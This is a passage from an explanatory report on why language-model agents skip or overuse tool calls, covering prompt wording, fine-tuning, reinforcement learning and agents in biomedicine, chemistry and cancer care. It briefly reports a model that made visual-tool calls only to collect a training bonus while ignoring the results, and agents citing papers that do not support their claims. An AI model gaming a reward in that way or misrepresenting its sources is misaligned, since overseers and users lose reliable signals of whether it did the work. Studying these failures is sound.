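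The probe does modestly better than asking the model directly. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the harness prompted the model to say whether it could solve the task without tools, then used the probability of a "no" to choose the opening sentence. This gave 87.1% accuracy at about 0.76 tool calls per task, compared with 90.4% for the probe at the same number of calls.

The When2Tool probe, like Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic probes, may partly detect how hard a task looks. A probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% accuracy at 0.47 calls per task, while the When2Tool probe reached 84.8% at 0.46. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't rule out the probe's use of surface clues. On six sets of ordinary search questions, where difficulty is harder to see in the text, the When2Tool probe ranked the right question higher only 67% to 80% of the time.

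Developers can use the method only on models whose activations they can read. Many commercial services also block the last step, supplying the opening words of a reply. For example, Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, says that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that do this.

### Wording that doesn't mention tools

The wording of a prompt can change the rate of tool calls even when the prompt doesn't mention tools. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. One set contains 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, and a chemistry program can answer all of them outright.

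Qwen3-8B was given five wordings of a question about how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule contains. For four of them, it called the counting tool and answered correctly. The fifth wording showed the molecule before the question. The model began counting in prose, reached its output limit before making a call, and gave a wrong answer.

When the harness put the program's result in the prompt, all six models averaged between 98% and 100% across the wordings. When they had to call the program themselves, five scored 92% or more, but Phi-4 scored 75%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a model that called the tool was almost always right, so most of Phi-4's shortfall must come from skipped calls. If Phi-4 was right on 98% of the questions where it called the tool, and on between 25% (pure guessing) and 57% (its score when reasoning without tools) of the rest, it skipped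 the tool on roughly 32% to 56% of the questions.

The wording also affected which of two models came out ahead. With tools available, the gap between a typical pair of models varied by 17 percentage points across the five wordings, compared with 2 points when the harness supplied the result. Among the models the researchers retested on the molecule questions, switching to the model's built-in call format or rewriting the tool description removed any detectable increase over reasoning without tools. Rejecting the first answer given without a tool call helped only some models.

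*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports that replacing "write" with "discuss" in a programming request can switch a model from calling a tool to replying in text. The text reply isn't necessarily a skipped call, because a user who asks to discuss a function may want only a discussion. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude may propose changes without making them when a user says "can you suggest some changes". A user who wanted the edits made would see this as a missing tool call.

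### Asking models to look things up

Less research has examined instructions that encourage tool calls than instructions that discourage them. When2Tool's chained tasks allow a comparison between the neutral prompt and the one that makes tools mandatory.

| Model | Calls, neutral | Calls, mandatory | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,180 | 1,438 | 21.2% | 28.8% |
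| Qwen3-4B | 1,719 | 2,002 | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,503 | 1,787 | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,634 | 1,797 | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,005 | 1,288 | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 985 | 1,243 | 62.4% | 77.8% |

The instruction raised the number of calls by 10% to 28%. Accuracy rose a lot for Llama-3.3-70B, barely changed for most other models, and fell for Qwen3-4B.

The effect was much larger in a test by Vercel, which develops the website framework Next.js. Vercel tested coding agents on features of Next.js 16 that were too new to be in the models' training data. It supplied the documentation as a "skill", a package of instructions and reference material that the agent can open when needed. Deciding to open a skill is much like deciding to call a tool. The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases, and its pass rate was 53%, the same as without any documentation.

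Vercel then added an instruction to explore the project first and open the skill before writing code. The agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases, and the pass rate rose to 79%. Wording affected the results even among instructions that required a call. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and followed its patterns too closely. In one test, it wrote the page correctly but missed a change to the project's settings that it made when told to explore first.

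The company got its best result by putting a compressed index of the documentation into a file that the agent receives at every step, along with an instruction to prefer retrieval over what it had learned in training. All the tests then passed. This left less to the agent, which still had to open the individual files but no longer had to decide whether to look for documentation.

These are a company's results on its own product, and the test was probably small. Every pass rate it reports fits a set of 19 tests, where 53%, 79% and 100% would be 10, 15 and 19 passes. The 56% skip rate is an upper limit on harmful skips, because an agent that passes about half the tests without documentation doesn't need it every time, at least by the reliability definition. Opening the skill in the other 44% of cases produced no improvement, which is more puzzling. The agent may have opened it mainly on tests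 it would have passed anyway, or there may have been too few tests to show the benefit.

Anthropic's guide warns that prompts written to make earlier models call tools more often may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call them too often. It advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", and says that "If in doubt, use [tool]" now causes unnecessary calls. The guide gives no call rates to support these observations. It still advises developers to check how Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 trigger tools, and how Claude Fable 5.1 triggers searches at low effort (a setting that makes the model do less work).

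A gentler approach is to explain why a lookup is worthwhile. Anthropic recommends giving reasons for instructions in general. One prompt in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) warns the model that obscure facts are easy to get wrong from memory and encourages it to check them before answering. The researchers chose this prompt to represent *overuse* of tools, so they evidently expected it to produce needless searches as well as useful ones.

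### Has any wording brought skips to zero?

Vercel's instruction came closest to eliminating skips, but "more than 95%" still allows roughly one skip in twenty. If the set contained only 19 tests, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the agent always opens the documentation. An agent that skipped it 15% of the time would still open it on all 19 tests in about one of every 22 runs of the set (0.85^19 ≈ 4.6%).

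Sun and colleagues report total calls under When2Tool's mandatory prompt but not how many tasks went without a call, so their results don't show how often the models still skipped their tools. Each chained task has three steps, and on a third of the tasks each step takes two calls, one to find a document and one to read it. Using the tools at every step would take about 1,800 calls. The two Llama models made fewer than 1,300, so they must have skipped many steps or merged several into one call. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B came within 15 calls of 1,800, but repeated calls on some tasks could offset skipped calls on others.

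Making tools mandatory can reduce the total number of tool calls. When Qwen3-4B answered 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require several facts each, it made 802 searches under the neutral prompt and 367 under the mandatory one. Its accuracy stayed at 26%. On 250 simpler questions from Natural Questions, it made 252 searches under the mandatory prompt, about one per question. The model may have treated a single search as enough to satisfy the rule. If so, the instruction could keep the model from skipping search entirely but encourage it to omit the second or third search that a harder question needs.

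Models can also simply fail to follow an explicit instruction, as all the ranked models did on some of the ToolFailBench tasks.

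## How does fine-tuning change the rate of tool calls?

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, can raise or lower the rate of tool calls and change which questions prompt them. In one study, two small models made 34% to 55% fewer calls on arithmetic and trivia after fine-tuning and answered slightly more questions correctly. But training against needless calls can also remove needed ones, and in some runs the model stopped using its tool altogether.

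Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies, so the model learns to call a tool or answer directly depending on which the examples did for similar questions. Preference training compares two replies to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, so it can teach a model to prefer a lookup to a guess, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, so tool calls become more common only if attempts that include them score better.

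### Labelling questions by what the model knows

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to call a tool only when its knowledge is insufficient. They have the model answer each training question several times without a tool, then estimate what it knows from the share of correct answers or, if there is no answer key, from how much the answers agree. Questions with a low estimate become examples of tool calls, and the rest become examples of direct answers.

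The tools are a calculator for arithmetic, document retrieval for general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics problems. The table compares each model before fine-tuning, when a prompt lets it choose whether to call a tool, with the same model after fine-tuning on the correctness estimate.

| Task and model | Call rate before | Call rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
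|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 45.2% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4% | 37.9% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 42.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 59.1% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 55.5% | 73.1% | 93.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 29.0% | 77.1% | 93.9% |

Xu and colleagues summarise this as a nearly 50% cut in tool use, which is about right for arithmetic and TriviaQA. On mathematics, the models made slightly more calls than before and their accuracy rose more than on the other tasks, so the training must have moved calls to the problems that needed them.

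The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how many skips the training removed. Llama failed 48.6% of the mathematics problems without help, while DeepSeek-R1 failed only 3.8%. Before training, 26.9% of Llama's final answers were wrong. If its optional calls worked as well as forced ones, Llama must have answered at least 23% of all problems directly and got them wrong, which is nearly half of the problems it couldn't solve alone. After training, only 6.9% of its final answers were wrong, so it can have given wrong direct answers to at most about 14% of the problems it couldn't solve alone, provided that training left its unaided ability unchanged.

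Before training, the models called tools about as often on questions they usually got right without them as on questions they usually got wrong, which Zeng and colleagues also found. After training, the more often the models got a question right without tools, the less often they called them.

The correctness estimate mostly worked better than the agreement estimate. On TriviaQA, Llama trained on agreement called a tool on only 25.1% of questions and got 77.0% right. The agreement estimate likely did worse because it counts a repeated wrong answer as known, so the training examples teach the model to give that answer without calling a tool.

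### More tool examples, fewer skips

Xu and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that contain a tool call while keeping the total number fixed. As the share rose, the models gave fewer direct answers to questions that needed the tool and made more needless calls. Xu and colleagues call these direct answers "overconfidence", though like Hu and colleagues they measured behaviour, not confidence. The share that minimised the two errors combined was different for each task.

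That lowest point counts both errors equally, so a developer who worries more about missed lookups should use a larger share of tool examples and accept the extra calls.

The paper's overall score puts a price on each call. It is

utility = accuracy − α × call rate,

where α is the cost of a call, set at 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for retrieval and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1. A retrieval call therefore has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points to be worth making. Qwen2.5-7B got 94.7% of TriviaQA questions right when it always used retrieval. If retrieval were that reliable on every question, the best policy under this score would be to answer from recall whenever the model had more than about a 55% chance of being right.

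One trained version of Qwen states a confidence score with its answer and calls the tool only when the score is below a threshold. On TriviaQA, its call rate was 30.3%, compared with 89.6% for the untrained model, and its accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 90.4%. Despite its lower accuracy, it had the highest utility of any Qwen method on that task. With α below about 0.17, the untrained model would have had higher utility.

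### Did SMART also cut needed calls?

*SMART* trains models on worked solutions that mix steps needing a tool with steps that don't. GPT-4o divided each question into steps and explained why each step should use a tool or rely on knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on these solutions.

The paper's reduction of "up to 50%" in unnecessary calls comes from Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Calls to a tool on problems the model could solve alone fell from 30.3% to 15.8% of all questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 66.2% to 37.8%. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Llama's figure fell only from 35.6% to 35.2%.

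After fine-tuning, the models still seem to have searched when they needed to on questions about current facts. The five models averaged 1.2 to 2.1 searches per question before training and 1.00 to 1.05 afterwards. Accuracy rose by 3 to 15 percentage points compared with the same models prompted to use tools as they saw fit. An average near one is consistent with one search per question, but the models could have skipped the search on a few questions and searched more than once on others.

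In another group of tasks, the user's request leaves out details, and the model's tool lets it ask the user for them. Four of the five models asked more questions after training, and all five recovered more of the missing details. SMART's training therefore doesn't simply discourage tool calls.

The mathematics results are less reassuring. Fine-tuning cut the models' average calls per question from 1.55–3.90 to 0.60–0.94. The researchers had kept only questions in which GPT-4o marked at least one step as needing a tool. If the test questions went through the same filter, an average of 0.60 means that Mistral-7B made no call on at least 40% of questions that needed one by the designer's definition. For Llama-3.1-70B, which averaged 0.94, the minimum is 6%.

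Some of those calls may not have been strictly needed, since accuracy rose for four of the five models. The exception was Mistral-Small, which dropped from 76% to 69.75%. Missing calls can't fully explain the drop, because the original model scored 72.25% without tools, so the training must also have weakened its mathematics.

### Teaching a model to ask or decline

A model that doesn't call a tool may still do something better than guess. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) introduced the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues later measured over-calling. Each question has four possible replies: a tool call, a request for missing details, a statement that the model can't answer with the tools it has, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always wrong, because the questions require live information, a database or a specialised tool.

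The researchers started with Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, a small open model, and trained it on existing examples of tool calls. They compared this baseline with two alternatives, one that added When2Call examples to the supervised training and one that followed the baseline with preference training. The preference training paired each correct reply with a wrong one, such as a request for details with a call that invents them. To protect the model's ability to make calls, they also paired correct calls with versions that had missing or wrong inputs.

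The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version, calculated from the paper's counts. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four written replies, so a "call" here is a choice among those replies, and no tool runs.

| Training | Chose the call when needed | Chose the call when it should ask or decline | Chose a direct answer when a call was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
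| Baseline | 97.4% | 54.1% | 0.5% |
| Supervised, with When2Call | 88.3% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Preference training | 76.6% | 15.5% | 1.3% |

Preference training had the highest overall accuracy, at 70.0%, compared with 68.2% for supervised training and 49.1% for the baseline. Its advantage was larger when the models wrote their own replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them. Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on wrong replies as well as right ones, which shows the model what to avoid. The two methods also used different amounts and mixtures of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong replies.

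When2Call claims that preference training avoids making the model too reluctant to call tools. It cites the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model writes the correct call with the correct inputs. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% at baseline, 57.5% after supervised training and 62.5% after preference training. On the paper's own benchmark, however, preference training made the model more reluctant. The model chose 992 of the 1,295 needed calls, compared with 1,143 after supervised training and 1,261 at baseline.

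The design of the tests may explain the disagreement. Training on pairs of correct and faulty calls could have made the model's inputs to its tools more accurate, which would raise its leaderboard score even if it made fewer calls. When2Call may also exaggerate the models' reluctance to call tools, because training made them familiar with the wording of the replies that ask or decline. For this reason, Ross and colleagues recommend having models write their own replies.

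When the preference-trained model skipped a needed call, it rarely answered from recall. In the 303 cases where this happened, it asked the user a question 148 times, said it couldn't answer 138 times, and answered directly 17 times. The skip rate alone would make this model look much worse than the baseline, although on a hazard question most of its failures would at least alert the user that it hadn't looked anything up.

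### How a model can abandon its tool

Reinforcement learning gives the model no examples of when to call a tool, so the change in call rate depends on what earns reward. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Calls rose from fewer than one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose too. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use image tools, and calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps. The paper presents this drop as efficiency, but the count doesn't separate needed calls from needless ones, so the same drop would appear if the model had stopped using tools that helped.

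In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case of a model abandoning its tools. They taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to zoom in on images and select frames from videos. They used supervised fine-tuning on 7,500 examples, then reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only correct answers, the share of attempts that used a visual tool fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps. Without the supervised stage, the share began at about 20% and also fell to zero.

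Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap" with two causes. The model is already good at reasoning in text but bad at using the new tool, so its early attempts with the tool earn less reward. Many training questions also don't require the tool, so the model can earn reward without learning to use it well.

A simplified calculation shows why the model may not recover. Suppose it calls the tool with probability *p*, and attempts earn an average reward of *R*ₜ with the tool and *R*꜀ without it. In the simplest form of this training, each step changes the model's tendency to call (measured as log-odds) in proportion to

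*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*ₜ − *R*꜀).

If direct answers are right 70% of the time and clumsy tool attempts 50%, the last factor is −0.2 and tool calls become rarer. Suppose *p* has fallen from 50% to 1%, and using the tool would now make the model right 90% of the time. The last factor is then +0.2, but *p*(1 − *p*) has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.01, so the push back towards the tool is about 25 times weaker than the original push away from it. In practice, the model is unlikely to have reached 90% accuracy with the tool by then, because it gets better at using the tool only by using it.

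To get out of the trap, Su and colleagues added a bonus for trying a visual tool. The bonus applies when the share of attempts at a question that use a visual tool is below a target, and it shrinks to zero as the share approaches the target. A separate penalty discourages too many operations in one reply. With this reward, tool use fell for about 50 training steps, stayed level for about 150 and then rose to about 80% of attempts.

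The model that stopped zooming in still scored higher on all four of the paper's benchmarks than the model it started from. On V*, which tests fine detail in large images, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.1%, compared with 84.3% for the version trained with the bonus. A developer who saw only the first two scores would have had no reason to suspect that the model had stopped using the tool.

A bonus can also produce calls that achieve nothing. Su and colleagues trained one version without examples of recovering from a bad tool result. It used the visual tools more and more, made many errors with them, and then ignored the results and reasoned from the text. It still earned both the bonus for calling and the reward for a correct answer, and its call rate would not have revealed the problem. *Pixelis* (2026) reports that a bonus for exploration raises tool use but leads to "tool hopping" unless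 another reward encourages coherent sequences.

Early rewards for tool use can have a lasting effect. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for using tools in the first stage of training and only for correct answers in the second. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five calls per question, compared with about one for a model rewarded for accuracy throughout.

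### Penalties for calling

Each tool call takes time and costs money, so many developers discourage calls by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty lowers *R*ₜ in the formula above and can lead a model to skip a tool that would have helped. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a uniform penalty may discourage calls on questions that require a tool, because it treats them the same as questions the model can solve alone.

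Researchers disagree about how much such penalties reduce accuracy. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method called OTC-PO as cutting redundant calls without reducing correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, attributes a 14.2% drop in accuracy to OTC. AdaTIR adjusts its reward to the difficulty of the problem, and reports 44.4% fewer calls and 6.6 percentage points higher accuracy than its baseline on the 2024 AIME problems. OTC's models could make three calls per problem and AdaTIR's only one, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable.

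OTC-PO may cause some skipping because of how it judges whether a model made too many calls. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), it compares each attempt with the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt at the same question. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly without the tool, and makes no call in four of its eight attempts. The chance that at least one of those four is correct is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If one is, the smallest number is zero and every call in the other attempts counts as excessive, even though the model would get the question wrong 70% of the time without the tool.

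*CARE-PO* also notes that this standard drifts as the model changes, since a model that calls less often will produce more correct attempts with few calls. It cites reports of search agents that collapsed during training and of rewards that gave the model nothing to learn from. The second problem can occur because this kind of training compares attempts at the same question, and an efficiency reward can cancel out the difference between their scores.

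*Learning When Not to Act* tries to measure what the tool adds. It prohibits tools in some attempts at each question and blocks any call the model tries to make in them, so training can compare results with and without the tool. This is similar to applying the benefit definition of a needed call during training.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) treats missed and excess calls separately. The model is rewarded for each required call it makes and penalized only when its total exceeds the required number by more than an allowance. If a question needs no tool, the model gets full reward for making no calls and none if it makes any. This design protects needed calls better than a flat penalty does, but someone must specify in advance which calls each task requires.

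Rewarding the model for choosing the right kind of reply also seems to help. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the When2Call accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 11.5 percentage points, to 80.8%. Without this reward, accuracy reached only 72.5%, mainly because the model became worse at recognising when not to call a tool. The model trained with the reward could still be making fewer needed calls, as in Ross and colleagues' counts, because overall accuracy doesn't measure those calls separately.

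### Skips among the errors that remain

Most of these methods are designed to lower cost and raise average accuracy. A developer can learn little from those measures about a small group of questions where a wrong answer could injure someone. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, because it examines the questions a model still gets wrong after training. It doesn't rank those questions by harm, but it does check whether a missed tool call caused the error.

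In one study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B were trained to crop and enlarge parts of images, with a reward only for the correct answer. Each model was tested with and without the tool throughout training. Both models improved, but more than 70% of the measured change also appeared when the tool was absent. Training made the tool less likely to cause errors on questions the models could already answer without it, but did little for questions they still couldn't answer without it.

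Ma and colleagues examined questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still got 370 of these questions wrong, and in 271 of those cases (73%) it did not call the tool. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. If that sample is representative, missed calls account for about 222 of the 370 errors, or 60%.

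This is a share of persistent errors, not a skip rate, because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. It does mean that the model often failed to zoom in when it most needed to, even after training with the tool.

More calls would not have fixed all these errors. In the 99 cases where the model called the tool and was still wrong, it enlarged the wrong part of the image 52 times. In another 37 it enlarged the right part but misread it, and in the remaining ten the detail was still too small or unclear. When Ma and colleagues added a simple bonus for tool calls, the bonus mainly changed how often the models called the tool and brought no lasting improvement on the hard questions.

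## Do agents in chemistry, biology and medicine skip their tools?

Agents in these fields do skip their tools, at rates that depend heavily on the task and the model. On a large set of open biomedical questions, DeepSeek-V4 gave about 31% of its answers without consulting any of its ten databases. A cancer-care agent built on GPT-4 missed 8 of the 64 tool calls that its designers considered necessary. On specialised chemistry tasks, an agent with 29 tools seems to have rarely missed the one it needed.

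The missed tool calls also differ in whether recall could replace them. A model may remember a chemical fact from training, but it can't recall a particular patient's latest blood test, so an agent that doesn't look up the result has to do without it or make it up.

### Open questions with ten databases available

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) presents 12,553 biomedical research questions with no settled answer. One is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance pathway could slow Alzheimer's disease. The model can search ten databases, including PubMed for research papers and PubChem and ChEMBL for chemicals. It has up to ten rounds of reasoning and tool calls before it must answer.

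Because there is no answer key, Jeong had a language model write a checklist of five to eight points for each question. The points cover facts to mention, uncertainties to admit, claims to support with evidence and errors to avoid. Each has a weight from 1 to 3. A model acting as judge then marks each point as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the score is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights.

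A question counts as solved if the answer scores at least 0.5. The checklist for the Alzheimer's question has a total weight of 18, and citing evidence accounts for only 2 of that. An answer from recall that made every other point and cited nothing would score 16/18, or 0.89, so a high score doesn't show that the model looked anything up. "Solved" means that the answer was well informed and suitably cautious, but not necessarily correct.

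The tool-call count comes from the logs, so it doesn't depend on the judge. Jeong reports it for three open models on a broad set of 1,969 questions and on a harder "priority" set drawn from published lists of research priorities. Jeong also counts non-attempts, where the model gives no real answer. The table shows both counts as percentages of all questions.

| Model and question set | No tool call | Non-attempt | Answered without a tool (possible range) |
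|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, broad | 31.3 | 0.8 | 30.5–31.3 |
| GLM-5.1, broad | 20.8 | 26.2 | 0–20.8 |
| Qwen3.6, broad | 19.6 | 19.5 | 0.1–19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4, priority | 62.3 | 62.3 | 0–37.7 |
| GLM-5.1, priority | 65.3 | 69.1 | 0–30.9 |
| Qwen3.6, priority | 22.1 | 26.3 | 0–22.1 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Jeong uses the term "agentic collapse" for any run without a tool call, whether the model answered from memory or declined to answer, and doesn't report how many runs were of each kind. The lowest possible share of answers from memory assumes that as many non-attempts as possible were runs without a tool call, and the highest assumes that as few as possible were.

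The range for DeepSeek-V4 on the broad set is narrow enough to be useful because the model almost never declined. It must have answered at least 600 of the 1,969 questions without opening a database. On the priority set its two figures are identical, so they probably describe the same runs. If so, the doubling from 31% to 62% means that the model mostly stopped answering when the questions got harder, not that it relied on recall more often. In a laboratory, failing to answer is much safer than guessing confidently.

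Non-attempts rose from 0.8% to 62.3%, which is abrupt enough that a technical fault could also be the cause. A run that timed out before its first call, or produced text that the harness couldn't parse, would appear in both columns. Reading a sample of those runs would show whether this happened.

None of these figures is a strict skip rate, because the questions are not labeled by whether they need a database. Jeong designed the benchmark for agents that gather evidence over several calls, so by Jeong's definition every answer without a call is a skip. The models did not generally avoid calling tools. GLM-5.1 made no calls on a fifth of the questions in the broad set but still averaged 12.6 calls per question. If that average covers all runs, it averaged about 16 calls on the questions where it made any.

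GLM-5.1 also skipped its tools more often in some subjects than in others. It made no call on 43.9% of questions about medical AI and informatics, 29.0% of those about surgery and 10.5% of those about cancer. Jeong suggests that collapse is more common where the databases return few results. A model that makes no call hasn't seen any results, but it may judge from a question's wording that the databases won't help. For example, one question in the informatics group asks how to include astrocytes, a type of brain cell, in computer models of neural circuits, and a database of chemicals would be little help in answering it.

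### What happened when Jeong blocked the tools

Jeong also tested GLM-5.1, which Jeong calls the most collapse-prone of the three models, without its tools. On 657 of the hardest questions, it solved 30.8% without tools and 26.6% with them. Jeong concludes that access to tools stops helping on the questions where agents need it most.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. A model that seldom calls its tools loses little without them, whatever the databases contain. The choice of questions also biased the test against tools. Jeong selected the 657 questions because GLM-5.1 and the two other models had all failed them *with* tools, which favours questions on which tools didn't help or did harm, and keeps any that GLM-5.1 could have answered well without them.

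GPT-5.5, which had no part in that selection, solved 66.7% of the 657 questions with tools and 60.8% without. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage because the margins of error overlap, but overlapping margins don't rule out a real difference. By a standard test, a gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time if tools made no difference. Most of the gain came from the easier questions. On the 423 questions that the three original models failed a second time, GPT-5.5 solved 59.6% with tools and 55.6% without. On the other 234, the totals imply about 80% with tools and 70% without.

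The checklist may also miss some of the benefit of looking things up. Without tools, GLM-5.1 earned 19.3% of the marks for citing evidence, slightly more than the 17.1% it earned with them. The checklist judge reads the answer and the tool calls but doesn't open the cited papers, so it may give credit for a citation from memory.

A citation is weak evidence that an agent found its claim in a source. In a separate audit of citations, the main judge, GLM-5.1, found that 15.9% of the 4,649 citations that led to a real record did not support the claim they accompanied. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

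*OpenBioRQ* is a preprint by a single author, and no group of medical experts has checked its grades. GLM-5.1 is one of the models tested and also the main judge. When Opus 4.7 regraded six other models, their solve rates changed by up to 4.1 percentage points, about the size of the gap between GLM-5.1's scores with and without tools. The test gives good evidence that models often don't use biomedical databases, but much weaker evidence about how much this hurts their performance.

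### Chemistry tools help most where recall fails

In chemistry, the benefit of a tool depends more clearly on the task. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 29 tools, including a PubChem search, web search, a Python interpreter and neural networks that predict reactions and molecular properties. They tested the agents on 14 specialised tasks, with 50 questions each, and on 386 exam questions. Both models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

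| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a structure code into a chemical name | 0% | 70% |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44% | 70% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% |
| Find starting materials for a product | 0% | 42% |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| College calculation problems | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Graduate exam questions | 40.5% | 33.8% |

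With tools, GPT-4o did far better on the specialised tasks in the table but worse, sometimes only slightly, on all three sets of exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the same pattern, except that its score on the calculation problems rose from 60.7% to 65.9%.

Yu and colleagues classified the GPT-4o agent's mistakes with a chemist's help. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the 102 errors came from tools that returned a wrong result, mostly the neural networks, so at most one error can have come from a skipped call. They report that the agent easily identified and used the dedicated tool for each of these tasks.

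On the school and college questions, more than 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning mistakes, such as applying a wrong fact or choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. The classification has no category for a skipped tool call. If an agent misremembered a boiling point and never opened PubChem, the mistake would count as a "wrong knowledge" error, so that category could include some skips. The researchers suspect that planning, choosing tools and interpreting their output distract the agent while it works on the problem.

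The agent chose tools well on specialised tasks, but it may not do so for questions about hazards, which are often closer to exam questions. GPT-4o had almost no chance of converting a structure code unaided, and the form of that request makes the right tool obvious. A question like "Can I store these two solvents together?" is in ordinary language, and a model can immediately produce a plausible answer.

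Later work on chemistry agents has produced more tools but little evidence about skipping. In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 137 tools for chemistry and materials science, along with more than 25,000 questions that each need a single tool call and several thousand that need more than one. They wrote many of the questions by starting from a tool call and having a language model invent a request that would lead to it. This is a sensible test of whether a model picks the right tool and fills in the right inputs. But all the questions need a tool, so the results provide little evidence about whether models skip their tools when a question seems answerable from recall.

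The best evidence on tool skipping in chemistry is still Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's molecule test. Its scores imply that Phi-4, one of the six models, often skipped its chemistry program.

### Missed calls in a cancer-care agent

Medical researchers have counted missed calls more directly. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer-care agent built on GPT-4. Its tools measure tumours on scans, predict genetic mutations from tissue images, look up mutations in a cancer database, search the web and PubMed, and do arithmetic. The researchers wrote 20 realistic patient cases and determined in advance which tools each one required, for a total of 64 calls.

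They also tested two open models on the same cases. The table converts their percentages to counts.

| Model | Successful calls | Failed calls | Missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 25 | 27 | 12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 | 32 | 27 |

By the designer's definition, GPT-4 skipped 12.5% of its 64 calls, and the small sample gives a margin of error from about 6% to 23%. Mixtral had more failed calls than missed ones, although Ferber and colleagues say its main shortcoming was its disregard for tools. Llama-3 missed 12 calls and made 62 unnecessary ones that failed. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

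Some of these calls were needed under any definition, because the model could not have learned the required numbers in training. For example, to find out whether a tumour had grown, the agent had to measure its area on two scans and divide one by the other.

Four medical experts judged that the GPT-4 agent's answers covered 95 of the 109 points they had expected, and that 6 of the 245 statements in the answers were potentially harmful. These totals don't show whether any of the eight missed calls led to one of the 14 missing points or to a harmful statement. Skipping a PubMed search might not have affected an answer, while skipping a mutation test could have changed the recommended drug.

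Without tools, GPT-4 covered only 30.3% of the expected points, but the difference can't all be due to tool calls. The agent also had a library of about 6,800 medical documents, which GPT-4 on its own did not have. After the agent had finished with its tools, a separate retrieval step supplied relevant passages from the library in every case.

### Right decisions without the blood test

An agent can skip a check and still do the right thing, which makes the skip hard to detect. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found nine such cases in a simulated hospital record system. Some tasks in the system ask the agent to look up a patient's magnesium or potassium level and order a supplement if the level is low. Two open models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-32B, each attempted 315 tasks twice.

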